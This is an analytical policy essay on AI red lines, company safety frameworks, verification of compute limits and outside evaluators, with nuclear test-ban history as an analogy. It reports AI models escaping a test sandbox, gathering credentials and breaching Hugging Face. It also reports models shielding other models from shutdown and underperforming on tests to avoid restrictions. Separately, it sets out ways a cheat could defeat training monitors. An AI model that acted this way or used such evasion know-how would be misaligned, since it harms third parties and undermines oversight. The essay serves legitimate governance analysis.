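The same red line covers AI that builds its own successor. Leading laboratories now use AI for a growing share of their research. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card's first version referred to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development".

The laboratories formally comply, because their staff approve the training of a model and assist by supplying the computers. But the statement doesn't specify how much approval or assistance is enough. Suppose that AI agents design, run and analyse 1,000 experiments in a month under a plan that a manager signed on the first day. The manager has explicitly approved the plan, but nobody has looked at the changes that made the next model better. Requiring a signature for every change would be too strict, since it would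 forbid routine automated tuning.

A workable rule would name the decision that needs approval, such as starting a training run above a certain size. It would also require a record of who decided, what they had read and how often they refused. If reviewers approved every request within minutes, an auditor could reasonably conclude that approval had become a formality.

Another approach is to test whether models could continue AI research without people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the company's evaluations of its models for automated AI research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses "uncontrolled" AI research as one of several dangers. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American AI safety institute, quotes China's main AI standards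 body as writing in September that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement. The memo does not suggest that the body regards this as a breach.

The closest thing to a company rule on improvement is a restriction Anthropic announced with Fable 5. It made Claude less effective at helping people build frontier models, to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that the company revised its description of these safeguards two days later. The restriction was aimed at competitors and presumably left Anthropic's own researchers free to use Claude as before.

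### Power seeking and cyberattacks

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and acknowledges that no human directed the models' actions. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

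The power-seeking line forbids actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence. OpenAI's agents gathered credentials and administrator access, and some pursued access that might help other agents but was no use for their own task. Nobody had authorised any of this, so it is a clear case of "unduly". The line concerns what a system does, so it applies even if, as a defender might reply, the agents mainly wanted to cheat on a difficult test.

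Earlier evidence of power seeking was weaker because researchers had staged the situations. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Berkeley study in which models protected other models from shutdown, although their instructions did not mention doing so. But Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that earlier results on models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. OpenAI's tests also put models under pressure, although nobody had written a scenario about escape. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

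For cyberattacks, the red line is the ability to autonomously cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. They obtained limited private data, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. The harm may therefore have fallen short of "serious", but the agents probably had the ability to cause serious losses, since a system that can take control of another company's production servers could do expensive damage to them.

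Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, noticed it first. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. One OpenAI team had seen some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have depended on the company to discover the breach and admit it.

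### Weapon development

AI systems now contain a great deal of knowledge that would help someone make weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one OpenAI model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. It is harder to measure whether such knowledge "substantially" increases anyone's ability to design a weapon. Laws and treaties restrict realistic experiments, so researchers often use harmless stand-ins. One recent trial found that models without safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone, whereas earlier trials, most of them small, had found little or no added benefit.

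Anthropic (2026), explaining a change to its safety policy, says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a red line, the statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) puts the burden of proof on developers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both released models with extra safeguards after failing to rule out that the models had reached a dangerous level of capability. Under the IDAIS rule, that failure should have counted against release.

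Whether safeguards satisfy the norm depends on what counts as an "AI system". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If the system includes those safeguards, Fable could comply while Mythos did not, but if the system is only the underlying model, either both forms comply or neither does. The distinction matters less for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

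The wording also covers specialised biological AI, which gets far less attention than chatbots. One survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found that 23% of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about 14% of the best-performing tools were both. Another survey, covering 375 tools, found that only 3% had any safeguards.

### Deception

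Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In some experiments they have also scored lower on tests of ability when told that a high score would restrict their release. These behaviours alone do not breach the Beijing red line, which forbids the ability to mislead designers or regulators "consistently". Bengio and colleagues found that models attempting this kind of behaviour typically failed in basic ways or were caught.

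Developers' own assessments since then have been mostly reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new signs that the model's aims conflict with its developer's. The company judged that Sonnet 5 posed a very low risk of this kind, but a higher one than earlier Sonnet models did.

A clean result is more reassuring if the test is good at catching deceptive models. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can deceive consistently. Honest models pass the test 95% of the time, and deceptive ones pass 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive is still about 9.5%. If the test caught half of all deceptive models, a pass would reduce the chance to about 5.5%. Nobody knows the true figures, because they would depend on how many deceptive models testers had missed.

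### Developers' own thresholds

Developers have written their own limits, which are more detailed than the Beijing lines and come with instructions for what to do when a model reaches one. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

| Framework | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | AI Safety Levels, partly based on dangerous capabilities | Stricter safeguards, or a pause if they were not ready |
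| OpenAI | "High" capability, which could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | Additional safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels, with early-warning alerts | Additional safeguards |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow lines for early warning and red lines for intolerable risk | Stronger controls at yellow, suspension of development or deployment at red |

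The Chinese framework is the closest to the Beijing statement. The laboratory's 2025 report covers tests for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Of the statement's red lines, only power seeking has no direct counterpart in the report. The report found that no tested model had crossed a red line, but seven months earlier a team at Fudan, also in Shanghai, had announced that AI had crossed one. The two groups reached different conclusions because they defined the line differently. The Fudan team tested whether a system could copy itself on command, while the laboratory tested whether it would do so unprompted. If two groups of experts in the same city can disagree about whether a red line has been crossed, officials in Washington and Beijing would have little hope of agreeing.

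The Chinese framework also has the firmest written response, a promise to suspend work if a model reaches the red zone. The value of that promise is hard to judge because it restricts no work until then. Anthropic made a comparable promise in 2023 and withdrew it when the higher levels came closer.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the commitment to pause unilaterally and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

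Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. The thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the hardest requirements alone. For example, a RAND report had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who spoke more bluntly about competition, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

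That is how a player in a trust dilemma reasons when it thinks the others are unlikely to hold back. It is also an argument for a shared limit. The contents page of Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In place of the old promise, the company publishes safety goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances.

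Dropping the promise did not itself cross any of the Beijing red lines, and a company that doubts it would keep a promise is right to say so. But reaching a threshold could previously stop the work, and now it leads to disclosure and whatever safeguards the company can manage. The policy also keeps changing, with Anthropic listing three further versions in April and May 2026. Even if each change was small, a foreign auditor would struggle to work out which rules applied to which model.

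### Whether the lines changed anything

Tracing any company's rules to the Beijing statement is difficult. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, a month before IDAIS first met, and claims credit for the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within a few months. No Anthropic employee signed the statement. Senior people from Zhipu and ByteDance did, but neither company is known to have adopted a rule that cites the red lines.

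The most likely traces of the red lines' influence are in Chinese research. The Fudan papers present self-replication as one of the few red lines in international consensus statements, and the 2024 paper has "red line" in its title. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which both have ties to the IDAIS dialogues, adopted red lines and early-warning levels after IDAIS had called for them. But Google DeepMind's framework also has early-warning alerts, so that idea may have come from there. Chinese officials heard about the red lines at the Beijing meeting, where they "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. By September 2026 the Chinese standards body was listing deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models.

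On one reading, the red lines failed to restrain AI development. Models acquired the forbidden abilities, developers continued to build stronger models, and in April 2026 IDAIS itself was asking mainly for controls on who could use dangerous cyber capabilities. On the other reading, the lines were useful as a shared list of things to test. They gave Chinese and Western researchers a common vocabulary and made it easier for a laboratory in Shanghai to publish findings that were awkward for both Alibaba and Meta.

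Both readings fit the evidence, because the Beijing statement probably had some influence on what Chinese researchers measured, but there is little sign that it affected what anyone built. It would be better evidence of restraint if a developer withheld a model, or stopped training one, and cited a Beijing red line as the reason, but no company is known to have done so.

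## Verifying restraint between rivals

A developer that stopped training a model because it reached a red line would struggle to prove this to a rival, since a halted project and a hidden one look alike from outside. American and Soviet scientists faced a similar problem with underground nuclear tests. They developed verification methods that did not depend on trust, and many of these were working before any treaty required them.

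### Seismometers near the test sites

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. A 1974 treaty already limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Soviet Union said it had temporarily stopped testing. Opponents of a complete ban argued that nobody could verify one. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the project was meant to show that verification was possible.

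An underground explosion pushes outwards on the rock in all directions and sends out mainly compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which two blocks of crust slide past each other, also produces strong sideways waves. Seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, could already pick up small Soviet tests from abroad. An array in Norway had clearly recorded a quarter-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan, 3,800 kilometres away. It was harder to tell a small bomb from an earthquake or a mining blast, especially if someone had muffled the bomb by setting it off in a large cavity. Nearby stations make this easier because they record high-frequency waves that fade over long distances.

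In July 1986 a team from the University of California, San Diego installed about a dozen instruments near Semipalatinsk, the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). By November the Americans were recording at three places, and the Soviets had almost finished permanent stations there. Each station would have seismometers in 300-foot boreholes, able to detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site. The Natural Resources Defense Council expected the first year to cost $2.4 million.

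In September 1987 the two teams also set off three large chemical charges in the region to show how sensitive the stations were and to study how well high-frequency waves travelled there. One instrument 255 kilometres from a ten-ton blast recorded it clearly, even though waves from a big earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at the same time.

The Soviet leadership approved the project, put the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov in charge and arranged for coverage in *Pravda* and on television. Velikhov and the American team's leader, Thomas Cochran, expected Soviet scientists to be setting up equipment in Nevada by November, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. But the Reagan administration would let the Soviet scientists visit the proposed sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring device that Washington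 preferred. Moscow did not take up the offer. When the Soviet seismologists came in November, their visas barred them from the sites they had come to help choose. NRDC planned to run the American stations without them and transmit the data to San Diego.

The same Academy's talks on biological weapons that autumn showed that Soviet enthusiasm did not prove good faith. The American biologists at those talks had only their hosts' word to rely on, while the seismologists had recordings of ground motion.

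### What the stations changed

NRDC reports that several influential members of Congress took the stations as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. It dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate just before the October summit in Iceland. NRDC had an interest in claiming credit, but its project at least made it harder to say that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments on its soil.

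Better measurements did not end the political argument. Between 1982 and 1990 the two governments renegotiated how to verify the 1974 treaty and a related one on peaceful explosions. According to van der Vink and Paine's history of those talks, opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring and called it a fatal flaw. Every method has some uncertainty, and how much to accept is a political choice, so a government that dislikes an agreement can always ask for more certainty than the instruments provide.

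On 1 August 1986, while the Soviet Union claimed to be observing its moratorium, instruments picked up a disturbance near Novaya Zemlya, another Soviet test site, in an area with few earthquakes. Smith, in *Geosciences*, explains that data from stations in the region could not identify the cause, but recordings from much farther away later showed that it was an earthquake. Without those recordings, a natural tremor might have been mistaken for a breach of the moratorium.

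### Twenty years of rehearsal in Geneva

In 1976, ten years before the NRDC project, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. This effort was slower than the NRDC's and not purely scientist-led, since governments chose the members. But the group's work was technical, and it continued through long periods when nobody was negotiating a test ban.

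The group learned mostly by running trials. In 1984 more than 30 countries spent about two months exchanging basic measurements, such as when each seismic wave arrived and how strong it was. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings and used data centres in Washington, Moscow, Stockholm and Canberra. Getting four centres to agree on one list of events was cumbersome, so the group switched to a single international centre for the third trial, which began in 1995 while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. When the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, the group already had a working prototype of the monitoring system.

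The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The network operates anyway and has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced. University stations supplement the network. Greg van der Vink, then planning director of a seismology consortium, called these extra stations a global "neighborhood watch" (NSF, 1996).

The scientists' task was possible because an explosion shakes the ground whether or not the country responsible admits it. They shared the recordings, so neither side had to rely on the other's summary. They had room to make mistakes in 1984 and 1991 because no country's security yet depended on the results. AI verification needs a signal that is just as hard to suppress, and computing power is the best candidate.

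### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips a training run needs is its total number of operations divided by the useful operations each chip performs during the run. California's law begins to count a model as frontier AI at 10^26 training operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second performs about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so a developer needs about 32,000 chips to complete a run of that size in 90 days.

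That speed fits Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, running at about 40% of its theoretical maximum. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, is a little more than twice as fast. The table also includes an assumed speed for newer chips and shows what happens if better methods cut the computation needed for the same result threefold a year for two years.

| Useful operations per second | Chips for a 90-day run now | Chips after two years |
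|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 (H100) | 32,000 | 3,600 |
| 9 × 10^14 (B200) | 14,000 | 1,600 |
| 2 × 10^15 (assumed for newer chips) | 6,400 | 700 |

If each B200 needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run draws about 28 megawatts today. That is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company. After two years it would draw about 3 megawatts, as many ordinary industrial buildings do. A cheat could also spread the work over a full year and need only about 390 chips.

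The main technical proposals are for larger runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deals with thousands of chips running for several months. Within a few years, a limit set at a fixed number of operations would therefore fall below what its methods can detect, unless the agreement lowered the number of chips that triggers monitoring, which would bring in many more universities and small companies. Even then, monitoring would not catch everything, because the arithmetic covers only the computing needed to repeat a known result. Staying at the frontier still takes far more chips than this, so a limit on the largest runs is easier to verify than a permanent ban on a given ability.

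### Telling training from ordinary use

The same chips can do banned work or answer customers' questions (inference), so a data centre full of busy chips is not evidence of a breach. Seismologists face a similar problem in telling mining blasts from nuclear tests, but this one is worse because legal computing is far more common than large mining blasts.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether an outsider could distinguish AI training from permitted work by measuring only the current supplied to a chip. A coil around the supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran inference or trained a model. Kimpson fitted a detector using only recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings of training, including training disguised in five ways. When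 the operator hid training by alternating it with inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 14,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 38,000 false alarms a day, although one alarm is too few to estimate a rate from. A monitor could ignore isolated alarms, since a real training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips together, but somebody would have to build and test that version.

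The detector's more serious weakness is how it learns. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording supposedly permitted work, the detector will treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would need to control that first recording. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead classifies work from telemetry, the readings that computing equipment reports about itself. These readings are easy to collect, but a rival would have to trust the equipment that reports them.

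Measuring electricity use also cannot show what the computing is for. According to InfoQ, a Chinese technology news outlet, Anthropic said at the end of November 2026 that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research meant to improve future models. Someone checking that promise would have to read the company's internal records, because an electricity meter could not show whether the model was helping to design its successor or writing a customer's software.

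### Five ways to check, and how each could fail

According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector has to confirm both that declared work is what the developer says it is and that there is no undeclared work, in known data centres or elsewhere. They identify six layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The table arranges these and related ideas by what an inspector would do.

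| Method | How a cheat could defeat it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Use older chips that nobody registered | A registry could start now, but reliable location checks need suitable chips |
| Checking records of computation | Forge the records, or design code and data to pass the check | Designs and small experiments |
| Inspecting sites | Refuse, delay or use an unknown site | Familiar from arms control |
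| Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers | Choose loyal people and frighten the rest | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Testing models without exposing their weights | Submit a different model, or one that recognises the test | Some parts exist, but rivals would not yet trust the whole |

Counting chips is the obvious starting point, because few companies can make advanced ones. A registry would record each chip's successive owners and when it was scrapped, but it would miss any chips that people did not enter. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that spreading a run across many small sites wastes computing power, so anyone cheating this way needs more chips in total, which makes a registry more useful. New chips could also be designed so that their location can be verified. Most chips already in use cannot be verified this way, and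 a cheat could combine them with newer, registered ones to exceed a legal limit unnoticed. This gap would last until the old chips wore out.

Records of computation would work more like a financial audit. The developer stores copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data used between them. Inspectors rerun a random sample of the intervals on computers they trust and check whether the results match. If 2% of the intervals were false, rerunning 150 of them would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The inspectors then add up the declared work and compare it with what the data centre's chips could have done, judging by their power use. A large shortfall suggests hidden work. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem that someone might write code and data specifically to survive a partial rerun.

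Network traffic offers a second set of records, since chips training one model constantly exchange data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures everything entering or leaving a cluster so that both sides can examine it later. The design is still schematic and leaves open which work an agreement should permit. Cloud companies already hold cruder information, such as chip-hours and power draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can use such measurements to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. An error rate of one in twenty is far too high for accusing a superpower, and the paper reports that accuracy falls when a developer splits training between providers.

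Inspections would catch some of what instruments miss, such as an unlisted hall of chips or a broken seal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes challenge inspections, which one side can demand if it suspects a violation. It also expects the United States and China to keep analysing evidence themselves rather than rely wholly on a joint body. Both governments would worry about what else the inspectors might see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends building AI data centres apart from other computing and from sensitive military sites. This may be the most urgent measure, because separating the sites costs little before construction and a great deal afterwards.

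Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology, so the same paper predicts that they will be critical if countries want verification soon. A secret training run needs engineers, and some of them may share the fear that led to the agreement. But people who knew about He Jiankui's experiment stayed silent, and engineers who spoke out about a state project would face prison as well as awkwardness. The draft treaty suggests that states could pay legitimate whistleblowers, but acknowledges that this might look like bribing people to betray their country.

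Testing a model without exposing its weights means running the test in a sealed computer that releases only the score. The developer would first publish a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if any of its weights change, and the computer would confirm that it had tested that model. A Chinese laboratory might reasonably doubt a sealed computer built around American chips. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise tests, so even a perfectly sealed computer could give a false result.

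### Whether the layers add up

Baker and colleagues think six largely independent layers of verification could give states real confidence, but that cheats will probably be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Imperfect layers can still be strong together. If each of the six had an independent 30% chance of exposing a hidden run, at least one would expose it with probability 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a penalty only slightly larger than the gain from cheating would then deter it.

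However, a secret data centre would defeat several layers at once, because sensors can't be installed at a site nobody knows about. If only whistleblowers and intelligence agencies remained, the chance of detection would fall to 51%, and the penalty would have to be almost twice as large. The Soviet biological weapons programme survived for years under similar conditions. So it makes sense to spend heavily on finding hidden sites, even though cables and chips make more attractive research topics. The verification research that IDAIS called for in Venice listed audits, software and chips, but not methods for finding hidden sites.

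### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to a working inspection system in 2026 is a set of private arrangements in California. In October Anthropic gave a team from METR, the American evaluation group, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company shows safety evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions, because making some of that evidence public would help criminals or competitors.

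Anthropic's terms for METR are generous by industry standards. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes six METR researchers with company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, including customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers whether it considers a removal justified.

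METR's first results show both the value and the limits of giving an outside group access to a company's private report. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Only someone who had seen both versions could have told the public how close Anthropic was to a factor of 2.

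In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Inspectors ought to be able to publish this kind of disagreement, as METR did.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair concern, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. Many Americans may find that an improvement, but officials in Beijing would probably see one American organisation vouching for another.

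OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it announced pilots with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols including a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution and cooling-off periods.

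OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say this falls far short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

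That rule would discourage the people an inspector most needs to hear from. A second rule makes this worse. Apollo, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), explains that it cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme breaks Altman's promise. He regards Goodfire's part as closer to contract work than to assessment.

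*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles also give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is normal practice for security holes, but under an agreement between rivals it would give a side that had broken a limit time to remove the evidence.

All these arrangements exist because the companies want them, and the companies choose the evaluators and set the scope. Like the Geneva group's early trials, the arrangements are still worth having, because they let people learn which rules matter while a mistake does little harm.

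### The deal to test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models once, in the summer of 2025, and published the results. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported that they later discussed making such tests a formal obligation. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, gives the proposed terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have searched the other's models for flaws and dangers, using the same access as paying customers. The agreement would have excluded unreleased models, and neither company would have kept the other's data.

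The talks reached the contract stage and then stopped, for reasons that nobody has made public. Ehsan (2026) offers some guesses in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, written for investors. A tester could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. And if a company released a model after a rival's written warning, anyone who later sued could use that warning as evidence. Both are plausible, but liability seems the better explanation, since the draft gave testers little that a paying customer could not already get. A law could address this by requiring testing of every developer, so that no company took on the legal risk by volunteering.

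Two American companies, a short distance apart and under the same courts, could not agree on modest terms for examining products already on sale. A Chinese and an American laboratory are unlikely to start with anything more ambitious.

### What a Chinese and an American laboratory would need

Many leading Chinese models are free to download, so an American laboratory can test them without permission, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. The first concession would therefore have to be American, perhaps supervised access for a named Chinese team, and the US government would have to allow it. In 1986 a visa rule was enough to keep Soviet seismologists away from their own project's sites, and access to a frontier model would alarm officials more than access to a borehole in Nevada did.

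Unreleased models matter more, because a laboratory can use a dangerous system internally without selling it. Neither side would send its weights to the other or give the other's staff free access to its offices, but they could use a small sealed cluster in a third country, such as Singapore. Each side would bring chips, and the other would pick some at random to take apart and others to use. Baker and colleagues say that clusters both sides can physically secure still need to be built. A few hundred chips would be a trivial expense for companies of this size.

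The laboratories would also have to agree on a test that does not teach the other side anything dangerous. Questions about weapons are a poor choice because a good set of questions is itself a guide. Testing whether a model can copy itself on command is better, because the Fudan researchers have published their method and both sides could agree in advance on what counts as success. Unclear results may need more data, as the tremor of August 1986 did, so the agreement would have to include a procedure for requesting it. Otherwise, each odd score would lead to an accusation.

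Verification between rival states should preserve METR's right to describe what Anthropic removed from its report, but not OpenAI's control over conversations with staff. China and the United States would each want people they trust to take part, so a joint team would be more credible than any existing evaluator. Its members would need protection from prosecution at home for reporting honestly.

Before testing any important model, the two laboratories could calibrate their tests, as the seismologists did with chemical explosions. Each would secretly train an old, harmless model to hide some ability, then hand it over for the other to examine. Both would learn how often their tests miss a hidden ability, which nobody knows today. If they missed half of them, they would know not to put much weight on a clean result.

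Such an exercise covers only the models a laboratory chooses to hand over. Finding the others would depend on chip records, inspections and people willing to talk, which companies cannot arrange across a border without their governments. Verification also takes time to develop, and the number of chips an inspector has to find is shrinking every year. The Geneva group needed eight years to reach its first large trial and another twelve to see a treaty.

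## Carrying scientists' agreements into government

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Seven came from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, from China. The Pugwash conferences continued throughout the Cold War and became the usual model for scientists who want to influence rival governments. The conferences and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American bomb project and helped found them, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

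### What Pugwash can take credit for

Supporters credit Pugwash with preparing the ground for the partial test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the 1972 treaties on missile defences and biological weapons. The evidence is better for some of these treaties than for others.

The clearest example of a Pugwash proposal reaching a head of government is a plan for monitoring nuclear tests. In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed using sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed black boxes, to check a ban on underground explosions. That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the talks stalled. The test ban treaty of August 1963 left underground testing legal, so it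 needed no stations.

Scientists' influence on missile defence policy is harder to judge. At a 1964 conference in India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Soviet participants disagreed, as did the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when American leaders put the same argument to him in 1967. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet scientists may have changed their leaders' minds, but the leaders also had other reasons to change course, since their own defensive system was expensive and worked poorly, and the Americans were about to fit several warheads to each missile.

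Historians also doubt how far the Soviet delegates could speak for themselves, since the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party approved them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the best case for their influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He argues that the centralised Soviet system was hard to get new ideas into, but a few well-placed scientists could manage it, and the state could then act quickly. In Washington, people could get a hearing for new ideas more easily but then faced more opposition. The Americans often brought ideas into government by taking jobs there. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended the Moscow conference of late 1960, and within weeks both were working in Kennedy's White House.

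A dialogue can do little to influence a state that doesn't attend. China stopped attending after that Moscow conference, and it built and tested nuclear weapons before it returned in 1985.

### Telling influence from coincidence

An official text may resemble an earlier expert proposal without having been influenced by it, since diplomats can think of the same things. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that experts influenced a particular text. If the text contains the phrase "human control", which governments would use 90% of the time with the experts' influence and 60% of the time without it, the observer's estimate should rise only to 39%. If the text instead contains an unusual detail that would appear 40% of the time with influence and 2% of the time without it, the estimate should rise to 90%.

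A scientists' meeting is more likely to have influenced a government decision if the decision includes an odd detail, such as a definition or a number, that governments would probably not have come up with alone. A document or person linking the meeting to the decision is also evidence, as is a government reversing its earlier position. The black boxes are clearly that kind of odd detail, but most of what the United States and China have agreed about AI is not.

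### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

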